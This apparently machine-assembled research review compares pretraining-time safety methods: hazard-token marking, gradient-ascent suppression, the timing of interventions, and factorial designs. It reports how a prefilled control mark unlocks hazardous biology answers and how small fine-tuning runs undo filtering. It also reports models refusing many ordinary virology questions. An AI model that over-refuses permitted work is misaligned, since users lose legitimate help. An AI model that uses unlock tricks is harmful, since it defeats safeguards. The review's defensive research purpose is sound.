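$$a = \frac{\mu_{\text{lab}} - \mu_{\text{clinical}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{lab}} - \mu_{\text{clinical}} \rVert}, \qquad h(s) = \cos(e_s, a)$$

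Here *e<sub>s</sub>* represents sentence *s*, and *h* is its hazard score. Training has two stages:

1. **Continued pre-training.** The model reads 5,000 of the biology papers behind WMDP-Bio and 10,000 Wikipedia documents. Every sentence in the papers with a hazard score above 0.15, about 40% of them, has the mark in front. Loss masking excludes the mark itself, so the model never learns to write it.
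2. **Fine-tuning.** The model learns to answer 2,000 hazardous questions correctly when the mark comes just before the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions when it does not. About 7,000 ordinary examples help preserve its other abilities.

The hazard score is a rough guide. In a paper on the Epstein–Barr virus, it marked a sentence describing which immune cells control the infection.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B as percentages, averaged over three runs. The last column combines questions on general biology, virology and subjects outside science. A model can score below 25% on WMDP-Bio because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

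| Method | WMDP-Bio | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |

Refusal training alone blocked the most dangerous answers, but the model also refused many ordinary biology questions. Token Inoculation avoided most of this damage. Both parts of the method contributed. Without the marks in continued pre-training, the model still answered 36.9% of the hazardous questions. The damage was greater in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), whose score on ordinary questions fell from 63.9% to 49.8%. With RMU, the same model scored 56.0%.

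When the models had to write answers instead of choosing from four options, the Token Inoculation model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions. The RMU model almost never refused and gave mostly wrong answers, but language-model judges found usable dangerous detail in 13.8% of its replies, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 3.5% for refusal training alone. Token Inoculation was still far from precise, since the model also refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions.

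Lee and colleagues think a model refuses more selectively if it retains knowledge of the hazardous subjects it refuses to discuss. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers among the marked examples from 30% to 100%. The models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones, though the correlation was moderate (0.54).

All these models had finished pre-training and instruction tuning before marks were introduced. Nobody has yet tested whether marking the text from the start of pre-training would create a cleaner separation.

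### What happens if a user supplies the mark?

The protection depends on who can place the mark and where. Lee and colleagues tested four arrangements with Qwen2.5-14B, using chat-format prompts. The figures are percentages.

| Arrangement | WMDP-Bio, correct | WMDP-Bio, refused | Ordinary virology, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's software puts the mark before the answer | 80.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
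| No mark | 10.1 | 86.3 | 25.3 |
| A user types the mark, and the software recognises it | 8.2 | 88.8 | 38.0 |
| A user types the mark, and the software reads it as ordinary characters | 2.3 | 97.3 | 77.7 |

A user gains nothing by typing the mark into a question, because the model learned to respond to it only at the start of its own answer, where users normally cannot write. But some services let customers write the first words of an answer, and a developer who offered this would have to stop them from including the mark. Lee and colleagues recommend blocking the mark in everything a caller sends.

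### Marking or deleting

A marked model keeps the facts that filtering would remove, and a single token, the mark, controls whether they appear in its answers. Marking therefore suits a company that serves its model only from its own computers. The company can add the mark for vetted virologists and leave it out for everyone else, without training a second model. With the mark, Qwen2.5-14B answered hazardous questions as well as the original model did. Modular designs also offer two versions of a model, but they usually lose some of that expertise. They provide stronger protection, though, because the public version lacks the module.

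The evidence on how knowledge of a subject affects refusals is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that it makes refusals more selective, but Rathi and Radford found that refusal training worked better after token filtering had removed the subject. The two experiments used different tasks. Rathi and Radford's models could refuse anything with unfamiliar medical words, whereas Lee and colleagues' models had to separate dangerous virology from harmless virology, which uses mostly the same words.

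Marking offers hardly any protection once the weights are public. Anyone who runs a marked model can immediately recover the marked material by putting the mark before the answer, whereas undoing a filter requires at least some text on the missing subject and some fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues exclude this case from their claims and say that an open model would need further defences. Anyone who downloads a model with control tokens can likewise ask for "bad" text, but this weakness is less serious for toxicity, because insults are easy to find and a little fine-tuning would make most models produce them anyway.

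## Can training push a model away from a subject?

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights could leave a subject out of the training data and also train the model to be bad at it. Glarou and Jaggi tested this in DETER. They filtered out medical documents and used some of them as negative examples, which taught the model to give such text a low probability.

Filtering alone does not push a model away from a subject, because the loss measures only predictions about text that remains in the corpus. A filtered model is still trained on text about cells, chemistry and nutrition, and the predictions it makes about drugs from that text may need only a small adjustment to be right. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a filtered model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one after about three steps of fine-tuning on such papers.

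### One suppression step in every fifty

The procedure is short:

1. A classifier ranks every document in the corpus by how medical it is. The developer removes the highest-ranked documents until they account for 20% of all tokens.
2. The most medical of these, amounting to 5% of all tokens, become the negative examples.
3. The model trains normally on the remaining 80%.
4. Every 50 steps, it takes one extra step on a batch of negative examples, in the direction that makes them less likely.

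The extra step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - c\,\eta_t\; U\big(\nabla_\theta L_F(\theta);\, s_F\big), \qquad L_F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and η<sub>t</sub> is the learning rate of ordinary training at step *t*. The multiplier *c* sets the strength of suppression, and was 5 in most of the main experiments. *L<sub>F</sub>* is the average log-probability of the *n* tokens in the batch of negative examples. This is the ordinary loss without its minus sign, so reducing it makes the text less likely. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it raises the ordinary loss, which training normally lowers. *U* is the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters, and *s<sub>F</sub>* is its running record of earlier suppression gradients. Ordinary steps use the same rule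 with *c* = 1, the ordinary loss and a separate record.

One extra step in every 50 adds about 2% to pre-training compute. The second record adds between a third and a half to the memory needed for the parameters, gradients and first record.

Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model therefore took roughly 63,000 ordinary steps and 1,260 suppression steps. They compared suppression with three baselines: the same document filter alone, token removal, and RMU, the unlearning method. They applied RMU to the finished filtered model, using as many medical tokens as suppression had used.

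### How much text it took to relearn medicine

The researchers attacked each model by fine-tuning it on PubMed articles until it predicted other PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The table shows how many million tokens this took, with the ratio to the number for document filtering in brackets.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
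|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 (1.26) | 0.17 (1.34) | 0.39 (3.05) |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 (1.51) | 0.17 (1.43) | 0.47 (4.07) |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 (1.50) | 0.16 (1.40) | 1.58 (13.53) |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 (2.16) | 0.15 (1.47) | 2.09 (20.36) |

Suppression was the hardest to undo at every size, and its lead grew with model size. If anything, the last row understates this growth, because the largest model used a weaker setting (*c* = 3). RMU showed no such trend. It was harder to undo than plain filtering here, but easier in Rathi and Radford's test. The results probably differ because Glarou and Jaggi added RMU to a filter instead of using it in place of one.

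The researchers continued the attack on the two largest models well past this point, to 16 million tokens for the largest. The suppressed models remained worse than the filtered ones, both at predicting PubMed articles and at answering medical questions. But by the end, the models with token removal did just as badly on the questions. Suppression's large advantage over token removal is therefore in limiting how well a model predicts medical text, and may not extend to limiting how well it uses medical knowledge.

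The attack also left the model worse at other subjects. Once the suppressed 521-million-parameter model had caught up on PubMed, its loss on correct answers to general questions was 0.71 higher than the unfiltered model's. The gap was 0.15 for the filtered model after its much shorter attack.

### The cost to other subjects

The next table shows how much each method raised the largest model's loss before any attack, compared with no filtering. The last three columns give the loss on the correct answers to exam questions.

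| Method | General web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

A rise of 4.09 means the model typically gives each token of a correct medical answer about a sixtieth of the probability the unfiltered model gives it. For biology, a rise of 0.59 means each token typically gets a little over half the unfiltered model's probability. The filter caused most of that rise, and suppression added only 0.15.

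Smaller models separated the subjects less well. At 113 million parameters, suppression raised the loss on biology questions by 1.01, more than any of the baselines did. In a side experiment with weaker suppression and a different optimizer, a model of that size had its loss rise by 0.75 on both non-medical biology abstracts and PubMed articles. At 224 million parameters, the loss rose by 2.02 on the abstracts and 8.11 on the PubMed articles.

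Suppressing one subject is likely to do some damage to neighbouring ones. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses unlearning in simple statistical models and finds that the side effects concentrate on examples that the model represents similarly to the forgotten ones. The results in DETER fit this pattern. Among biology abstracts, suppression did the most harm in fields close to medicine, such as immunology and neuroscience. In a real application, a developer would most want to keep the model useful in these fields.

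### Why gradient ascent does less harm during pre-training

Gradient ascent has a poor reputation as a way to remove knowledge from finished models. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used only gradient ascent to make a model forget facts about fictitious authors. The model's general performance quickly fell to zero, and it began to write gibberish.

The cause is in the gradient. Before the network outputs probabilities, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If the correct token has probability *p*, an ordinary training step pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, and a suppression step pushes it down equally hard. Ordinary training therefore slows down as it succeeds, and at *p* = 0.99 it hardly changes the score. Suppression pushes hardest when *p* is already close to zero. It also has no natural stopping point, because it works by gradient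 ascent on a loss that has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues showed that this ascent can move a model away from its starting point at a constant speed.

In DETER, 50 ordinary steps follow each suppression step and repair much of the damage. Unlearning methods usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model on general text. Glarou and Jaggi tried such a penalty with one of their other suppression losses and found that it used more compute without improving the result, presumably because ordinary training already has the same effect. DETER's suppression steps use five times the normal learning rate, but they are so rare that the suppression learning rate, averaged over ordinary steps, is only a tenth of the normal rate. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which works on finished models, instead keeps ascent stable by giving it a smaller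 learning rate than the steps that preserve other knowledge.

The most direct evidence that mixing gradient ascent into pre-training matters comes from the 521-million-parameter model. The researchers applied the same gradient ascent, on the same documents, to the finished filtered model, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other text. General loss rose about as much as with suppression during pre-training. But undoing the change took only about 1.05 times as much text as undoing the filter, while undoing suppression during pre-training took 13.53 times as much.

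Gradient ascent has also worked alongside ordinary training in a project with a different purpose. *CoPeP* (Patil, Malviya and colleagues, 2026) updated a 120-million-parameter protein language model on ten yearly releases of a protein database. At every step, one version of the model learned from current sequences and used ascent to unlearn those that the database's curators had since dropped, many of which were probably not real proteins. This version did not collapse, and it predicted real proteins better than a model that simply trained on each release in turn. It was also among the best at predicting the effects of mutations.

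Adding ordinary training steps does not always make gradient ascent work, however. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) alternated ascent with ordinary steps on image classifiers that were already trained. Most runs either changed the model little or broke it. They attribute this to correlations between the data to forget and the data to keep. In a simplified case that they could solve exactly, such correlations made the procedure move the model away from what retraining without the unwanted data would produce, so doing nothing would have been better.

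Part of this criticism does not apply to DETER, which aims to make a model worse at medicine than one never trained on it, but the point about correlations does. Medicine is a fairly distinct subject on the web, and a developer would have a much harder time suppressing dangerous virology while keeping vaccine research.

### Why suppression needs its own optimizer record

Optimizers remember past gradients. AdamW, a common one, keeps two running averages for each parameter:

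$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

It then moves the parameter by an amount proportional to *m*/√*v*. Here *g* is the newest gradient, *m* is a smoothed direction, *v* tracks the typical size of the gradients, and β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> set how slowly the averages change.

If ordinary training and suppression share these averages and β<sub>1</sub> is 0.9, a common choice, then only a tenth of *m* on a suppression step comes from the medical text. The rest is left over from ordinary training. On the next ordinary step, 9% of *m* still pushes the model away from medicine, then about 8% on the step after that, and so on. Sharing *v* also means that a sudden medical gradient can move a parameter a long way if ordinary text rarely affects it, because its *v* is small.

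Glarou and Jaggi compared separate and shared records at about the same loss on general text. The main models used Muon, a newer optimizer that keeps only a smoothed direction for most weights, and some smaller ones used AdamW. The table shows the rise in loss before the attack and how much text it took to undo suppression, as a multiple of the amount needed to undo filtering.

| Optimizer and model size | Record | Biology abstracts | PubMed articles | Text needed to undo |
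|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, 113 million | Separate | +0.57 | +0.47 | 1.66 |
| Muon, 113 million | Shared | +25.60 | +10.99 | 1.62 |
| AdamW, 224 million | Separate | +2.02 | +8.11 | 3.35 |
| AdamW, 224 million | Shared | +54.10 | +25.23 | 2.47 |

With shared records, the models became far worse at predicting biology text than if they had assigned equal probability to every token in the vocabulary. Their loss on medical text was also much higher, but nearly all of the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps of the attack. A high loss before an attack is therefore a poor guide to how long the attack will take. Keeping only *m* separate was not enough either, because it severely damaged the model's general performance at 113 million parameters.

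Separating the two has a precedent in unlearning. *DualOptim* (2025) edits a finished model with one optimizer for forgetting and another for retaining. The forgetting optimizer is adaptive because the forgetting gradients vary so much in size. A follow-up, *DualOptim+* (2026), adds a shared base record to the separate ones. DETER did not test this arrangement.

### Seven ways to suppress

Gradient ascent is a crude objective, because it lowers the probability of the actual next word without specifying what the model should predict instead. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six more careful alternatives:

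- **Truncated ascent** stops pushing on a token once its probability is lower than an even spread over the vocabulary would give it.
- **Local entropy** evens out the scores of the 5,000 likeliest tokens.
- **Maximum entropy** pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability.
- **Uniform-target self-distillation** pushes only the actual token towards that even share, and keeps the relative odds of all the others.
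- **Past-self distillation** makes the model imitate an early copy of itself on medical text. The copy dates from 5% of the way through training, when it knew little medicine.
- **Small-model distillation** makes it imitate a 61-million-parameter model trained on filtered text.

Gradient ascent gave the best trade-off between resistance to relearning and general loss. Undoing past-self distillation took 1.42 times as much text as undoing filtering, while undoing ascent at about the same general loss took at least 1.8 times as much. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the alternatives do worse because they add assumptions about what the model should predict, when ordinary training can settle that better by itself. This doesn't explain why truncated ascent, which makes no such assumption, also did worse. Pushing a token's probability far below an even share may be what makes the subject slow to relearn.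 The comparison used models with 113 million parameters, and only the best objectives were repeated at 224 million, so the ranking could change in larger models.

They also tried suppressing only the medical tokens in each document, by analogy with token filtering. These tests used models with 113 million parameters and similar general loss. When they used whole documents, undoing suppression took 3.05 times as much text as undoing filtering. When they used only medical tokens, it took 2.43 or 2.94 times as much, depending on how they chose the tokens. The version that was easiest to undo did slightly less harm to the model's performance on biology.

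Selecting tokens makes less difference here than in filtering, because the negative examples are the most heavily medical documents in the corpus and about 70% of their tokens are medical. It might help more in a longer training run, because the developer would need to use documents that mix more subjects.

### How far the result goes

The 20-fold increase is measured from a tiny starting point. Each step of the attack used 40,960 tokens, and in the largest model, undoing the filter took two or three steps while undoing suppression took about 51. If the filter had lasted one step longer, the ratio would have been about 15. The attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to undo suppression, which is equivalent to a few hundred research papers, or 0.01% of the text used in pre-training. Fine-tuning a model of this size on that much text takes minutes on a single modern GPU.

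O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with more than 140 times as much text, and the models still scored lower than the unfiltered one, though the test used exam questions rather than text prediction. Nobody has tested a suppressed model against an attack that long, so it is unclear whether suppression keeps an attacker from acquiring a capability or only slows the attacker for the first few minutes.

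The evidence on scale is also limited. The researchers pre-trained each model once and repeated only the fine-tuning, so the jump from about 4 times to 13.5 times between the two middle sizes could be partly due to chance. All the models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and medicine was the only subject tested.

The attacks were reasonable but limited. Glarou and Jaggi tuned the learning rate and schedule for each model and used the optimizer that had trained it, since a different one was slower. They did not try other ways of modifying the weights. As Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, slow recovery under one fine-tuning set-up does not guarantee slow recovery under another.

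Labelling errors could matter more for suppression than for filtering. If a filter wrongly removes a page on sports nutrition, the model loses one page, but if that page is also used as a negative example, the model learns to predict similar pages badly. Glarou and Jaggi therefore chose a strict threshold. In a test, 94% of the negative examples it selected were medical, but it missed about half of all medical documents, so whole branches of medicine could be missing from the negative examples unnoticed. The effect did spread to PubMed articles and exam questions that the model had never seen, but the researchers did not test how it changes with a worse classifier.

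DETER did not compare suppression with two alternatives, gradient masking and tamper-resistant training. In tamper-resistant training, developers simulate fine-tuning attacks and train the model to withstand them. They normally do this to finished models, where it has not worked well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that running it for longer, or during pre-training, might make it stronger. DETER's results make that suggestion more plausible, because plain gradient ascent, one of the weakest unlearning methods, became the most durable in the comparison when applied during pre-training.

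## When in training should each intervention start?

In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about misaligned AIs raised a model's misalignment rate by six percentage points when the team spread them throughout training, and by almost 30 when it added them only at the end. Two teams could therefore test the same intervention at different stages of training and reach different conclusions. Most studies use only one starting point, but a few have varied it.

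### A curriculum for safety data

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used the rewritten pages, refusals, moral lessons and warning tags from *Safety Pretraining*. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Three models switched from text with the unsafe pages removed to a mixture that included the safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth, labelled 100%, trained only on the filtered text. The researchers ran the comparison with and without the tags.

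All the models then had the same instruction and refusal training, followed by one pass through school mathematics problems. The researchers measured attack success rates at each stage, with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, which drops candidate answers that the model would probably follow with a warning tag. They also attacked the models with strings of characters optimised to make them comply. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

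| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and refusal training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

When the interventions started mattered most after the mathematics fine-tuning. Before post-training, the filtered model was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling. This agrees with the earlier finding that training on only the safest pages did not help.

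SafeBeam probably works better with an early start because it relies on the model's prediction of the tag, and a model that starts earlier gets more practice. The team also trained a simple classifier to tell safe web pages from unsafe ones using the model's internal activity. The classifier worked better the earlier the safety material began, especially with tags. But the model that best separated safe from unsafe text was not the safest under ordinary sampling. A model can apparently represent the difference between safe and harmful text without acting on it, unless a method like SafeBeam uses that difference.

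The optimised strings are an exception, which surprised the researchers. SafeBeam worked much better against them in models that had first been trained only on safe text for a while.

Starting the intervention early did not make the models much more reluctant to help. With ordinary sampling, the early-start models answered slightly more harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more harmless requests, but their answers were more helpful.

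### What changed between the two versions

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, concluded that developers should introduce safety material early. The second, from February, makes the advice depend on how the finished model will generate text. It favours an initial period of safe text for ordinary sampling, and starting at the beginning for SafeBeam. The first version's detailed results already supported a delayed start for ordinary sampling, where the models that started 20% or 60% of the way through training did best. The earlier conclusion is still cited, for example by Glarou and Jaggi, who describe the study as showing that an earlier start generally makes a model more robust to later fine-tuning.

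Both versions of the advice are subject to a confound, because a model that starts later also sees less safety data. A model that starts at 0% trains on the safety mixture for all 600 billion tokens, one that starts at 20% for 480 billion, and one that starts at 60% for 240 billion. The researchers reply that safety does not rise steadily with the amount of safety data, because under ordinary sampling the models with the most were not the safest.

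That reply rules out the idea that more is always better, but it doesn't show that timing is responsible. The best amount could lie in the middle, as it did when Li, Chen and colleagues added 4chan text to their training data. The reply also doesn't cover the first three SafeBeam results, where the model with the most tagged text did best and the amount alone could explain why. A clearer test would give two models the same 240 billion tokens of the mixture, with one model getting them at the beginning of training and the other at the end.

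The differences between models are also less certain than they appear in the charts. The error bands for ordinary sampling come from generating answers five times, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained. Repeating the training would have been expensive, since a single run used 32 GPUs for six or seven days.

### Filters should start at the beginning

If filtering starts late, the model may already have learned the subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models of up to 521 million parameters and turning on loss masking, one of their two forms of token filtering, at different points. Masking that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than masking throughout, as measured by the compute slowdown on medicine. For example, if masking throughout would have set a model back 100-fold, masking only the last 60%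 would set it back about 10-fold. Once masking starts, the model is no longer trained to produce medical text, but it evidently keeps much of what it learned before.

They ran this test because a developer with a very large corpus might prefer to filter only part of it, or only the text for mid-training. The result suggests that partial filtering would not be worth the compute it saves, particularly since filtering takes so little compute compared with training a large model.

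Rathi and Radford also argue that if most of the benefit comes early, a developer could train a filtered model and then teach it the missing subject to make a second version for trusted users. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. The timing experiment does not test this, because every model in it kept the filter on until the end. It is also hard to see why the same training would cost an attacker much more than the developer, unless the attacker lacks good text on the subject or enough computing power.

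### Can a filter stop before mid-training?

The text used in mid-training, the last phase, is often more scientific than ordinary web text, so developers need to know whether it can reintroduce a subject they filtered out of the main phase.

*Deep Ignorance* comes close to answering this question but does not test a filter in pre-training alone. All four of its filtered models used some filter in both pre-training and mid-training. Their scores on the strict multiple-choice questions differed by less than three points. With 868 questions, the margin of error from the choice of questions alone is about three points either way, so these scores cannot show whether a strict filter matters more in pre-training or in mid-training.

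Based on a rough calculation, such a model would probably relearn a good deal. Mid-training used 50 billion tokens, and the weak filter removed about 5% of the documents. If those were of average length, they contained about 2.5 billion tokens, roughly eight times as much text as the team used in its fine-tuning attacks. Many were false positives, so the amount of relevant biology would be smaller, but still potentially substantial.

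Another team could find out with fairly little compute. O'Brien and colleagues have released four models as they stood after 500 billion tokens, just before mid-training. One is unfiltered, and the other three were trained with filters of different strictness. Putting a filtered model through ordinary mid-training would take less than a tenth of the compute needed to train a new one from scratch.

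### Suppression gains from a later start

Suppression behaves differently. Glarou and Jaggi started it at 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training, with the document filter in place from the beginning. They kept the number of suppression steps the same by taking one every 50, 40 or 20 ordinary steps, respectively. They also adjusted the suppression strength so that models of the same size had about the same loss on general web text.

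The table shows how much medical text it took to undo the treatment, as a multiple of the amount needed to undo filtering alone. The last two columns show how much the loss on correct exam answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. The team did not test a 20% start at the largest size.

| Parameters | Start | Text needed to undo | General questions | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
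| 113 million | 0% | 3.05 | +0.10 | +1.01 |
| 113 million | 20% | 3.01 | +0.09 | +0.90 |
| 113 million | 60% | 3.67 | +0.07 | +1.18 |
| 224 million | 0% | 4.07 | −0.05 | +0.73 |
| 224 million | 20% | 6.11 | −0.08 | +0.72 |
| 224 million | 60% | 6.78 | +0.03 | +0.96 |
| 521 million | 0% | 13.53 | +0.17 | +0.70 |
| 521 million | 60% | 16.01 | +0.22 | +1.02 |

Starting at 60% gave the most resistance at every size, but it also harmed biology the most, and the extra harm grew from 0.17 in the smallest model to 0.32 in the largest. At 0.32, the late-start model typically gives each token of a correct biology answer about a quarter less probability than the early-start model does. The late start also means an attacker needs 1.83 million tokens of medical text instead of 1.58 million, or about six more steps of fine-tuning. For a developer who cares about biology, that added resistance doesn't seem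 worth the extra harm.

Glarou and Jaggi conclude that an early start becomes more attractive as models grow. When they plotted resistance against general loss, the early-start model fell short of the late-start ones at the two smaller sizes and came close at 521 million parameters. The table supports this less clearly, because an early start achieved 83% of the late start's resistance in the smallest model, 60% in the middle one and 85% in the largest. Each setting had only one pre-training run, so the middle figure could be due to chance.

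### Why later suppression might be harder to undo

A later start meant less safety data in the curriculum study, whereas here it meant the same number of suppression steps but smaller ones. The size of a suppression step depends on the ordinary learning rate, which falls to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, and the late-start models also used a lower multiplier. At 521 million parameters, the learning rates of the late-start suppression steps add up to about a quarter of the early-start total. The late start therefore gave more resistance with less suppression overall.

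One possible reason is that suppression steps work better when taken more often. To test this, Glarou and Jaggi trained another model with 113 million parameters that took a suppression step every 20 ordinary steps from the start of training. It took two and a half times as many suppression steps as the late-start model, but undoing them required only 2.77 times as much text as undoing the filter, compared with 3.67 times for the late start. The shorter interval alone therefore does not explain the difference. The test is imperfect, though, because the researchers had to weaken the steps to keep the general loss the same.

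They suggest that a young network has not yet separated the features it uses for medicine from those it uses for everything else, so pushing it away from medical text at that stage would disrupt shared features instead of medical ones. A larger network might make the separation sooner, which would explain why an early start harms it less. They did not examine the networks' internal activity to test this. Another possibility is that ordinary training gradually repairs the effects of suppression, and has less time to do so when suppression comes late.

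Gradient ascent applied after pre-training took hardly more text to undo than filtering did, so waiting until then is too late, at least for this method. The benefit must either disappear at some starting point between 60% of the way through training and the end, or depend on ordinary training continuing after gradient ascent begins. The team tested no starting points in that range.

### Tags in pre-training or in fine-tuning

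*Safety Pretraining* made a similar comparison for warning tags. SafeBeam kept the attack success rate at about 8% after the mathematics fine-tuning when the tags were in the pre-training text. The rate was about 30% when the team introduced the tags only during fine-tuning. This comparison also mixes timing with quantity, because a fine-tuning set is far smaller than a pre-training corpus and so gives the model far fewer examples of what the tag means.

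Models may need this much practice with tags because the tags have to work on every kind of harmful text. The safety verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data* also worked better when the model had seen them in pre-training, though the advantage in recognising unsafe answers shrank as the models grew. But the documents about well-behaved AIs in *Alignment Pretraining* worked almost as well when the model trained on them only briefly after pre-training as when they were included from the start. These documents closely resembled the test questions, so a small number may have been enough to teach the model what the test measured.

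### Different interventions, different starting points

The results suggest that the best time to start depends on the intervention, and earlier is not always better. A filter works only by keeping harmful text out of training, so any such text the model trains on before filtering starts makes the filter less effective. Suppression and text about good behaviour act on what the model has already learned, which may be why they can start later, sometimes with better results. Tags fall in between, since a model can learn them late but recognises harmful text more reliably when it has trained with them for longer.

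This explanation came after the results, and the evidence for it is thin. The curriculum study used models with 1.7 billion parameters, while the experiments on delayed filtering and suppression used models with at most 521 million and covered only medicine. But developers can start different interventions at different times. The most resistant model in Glarou and Jaggi's timing experiment was trained with filtering from the first step and with suppression only after 60% of training.

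## How is the effect of each layer separated from the others?

The most resistant model in Glarou and Jaggi's timing experiment had both a filter and suppression. To find out how much each contributed, a researcher has to compare that model with others that had only one or neither. Researchers can arrange these comparisons in several ways, which can lead to different estimates even when every measurement is exact.

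### Changing one thing, or adding one thing after another

The simplest design changes one part of a training recipe in each run. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses this design to test a method that adds short first-person reflections to training documents. Each of seven variants changes one component, for example by moving the reflections to the end of the document or writing them in the third person, and keeps the data, network and optimizer settings the same. For harmful documents, one variant computes the loss only on the reflections, which separates the effect of receiving harmful text as input from the effect of learning to generate it.

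If each run contains only one change, researchers cannot tell whether two changes would reinforce each other or cancel out. A single change may also alter more than it seems to. For instance, adding reflections only to harmful documents also reduces the total number of reflections, unless researchers add more to each document.

A cumulative design adds interventions one at a time and measures the model after each, as *Safety Pretraining* did with its rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. This helps a developer decide whether the next intervention is worth adding. But each measured gain depends on which interventions were already in place, so if two of them prevent the same harmful answers, the one added first will appear responsible for the whole improvement.

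### Eight runs with invented results

A factorial design trains a model for every combination of the choices being tested. With three layers of intervention, each either on or off, this takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs. The design can include any choice a developer makes, such as the starting times compared in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*

Suppose a team wants a model to be bad at virology and gives each finished model an exam with written answers, on which guessing scores close to zero. The team uses a filter as the data intervention, a module it deletes after training as the architecture intervention, and suppression as the objective intervention. The scores in the table are invented.

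| Filter | Deleted module | Suppression | Virology score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 65 |
| Yes | No | No | 50 |
| No | Yes | No | 55 |
| No | No | Yes | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 40 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 35 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 25 |

The main effect of an intervention is the average score of the four runs that had it minus the average of the four that did not. For the filter, this is

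$$\frac{50+40+35+25}{4} - \frac{65+55+60+50}{4} = 37.5 - 57.5 = -20$$

The same calculation gives −10 for the module and −10 for suppression.

These averages hide something about suppression. Without the filter, it lowers the score by only 5 points, from 65 to 60 or, with the module, from 55 to 50. With the filter, it lowers the score by 15 points, from 50 to 35 or from 40 to 25. The difference of 10 points is the interaction between the filter and suppression. A plausible cause would be that ordinary training keeps teaching the virology that suppression pushes out, unless the filter has already removed it from the text. The module lowers the score by 10 points whatever else the recipe contains, so it has no interaction with either. If *F*, *M* and *S* are 1 when the filter, module and suppression are on and 0 when they are off, one equation reproduces all eight scores:

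$$y = 65 - 15F - 10M - 5S - 10FS$$

The simpler designs miss the interaction or assign it to the wrong intervention. Adding each intervention alone to the plain model lowers the score by 15, 10 and 5 points, which would predict a score of 35% with all three, but the actual score is 25%. Removing each one from the full recipe raises the score by 25, 10 and 15 points. These add up to 50, although the whole recipe lowered the score by only 40. In a cumulative study that adds the filter first and suppression last, each appears to lower the score by 15 points. In the opposite order, suppression appears to lower it by 5 points and the filter by 25.

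The factorial design also needs fewer runs for a given precision, because each run counts towards every main effect. If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 2 points, a comparison of two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. A main effect compares two averages of four runs, so its standard error is 1.4 points. To get the same precision by changing one thing at a time, the team would need four runs of the plain model and four of each altered model, or 16 in all instead of eight.

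Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. The standard error of the 10-point interaction is 2.8 points, twice that of a main effect. If the scores varied by 5 points between seeds instead of 2, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the team could not be confident that the interaction was real.

Whether two layers appear to interact can also depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 tokens to restore a capability, a filter multiplies this by 10, suppression multiplies it by 3, and the two together multiply it by 30. The layers act independently if their effects are measured as multiples, since 10 times 3 is 30. If the effects are measured as added tokens, the filter adds 9,000 and suppression adds 2,000, but together they add 29,000 rather than 11,000, which looks like a strong interaction. A team should therefore choose its scale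 before it sees the results.

### What researchers have crossed so far

Glarou and Jaggi varied the data and the training objective independently in models with 113 million parameters. They trained some models on filtered text and others on unfiltered text, and tried four strengths of suppression with each. Even without the filter, suppression made the models slower to relearn medicine, although they had also trained normally on the documents that the suppression steps pushed them away from. But at the same loss on general text, suppression was substantially harder to undo when combined with the filter.

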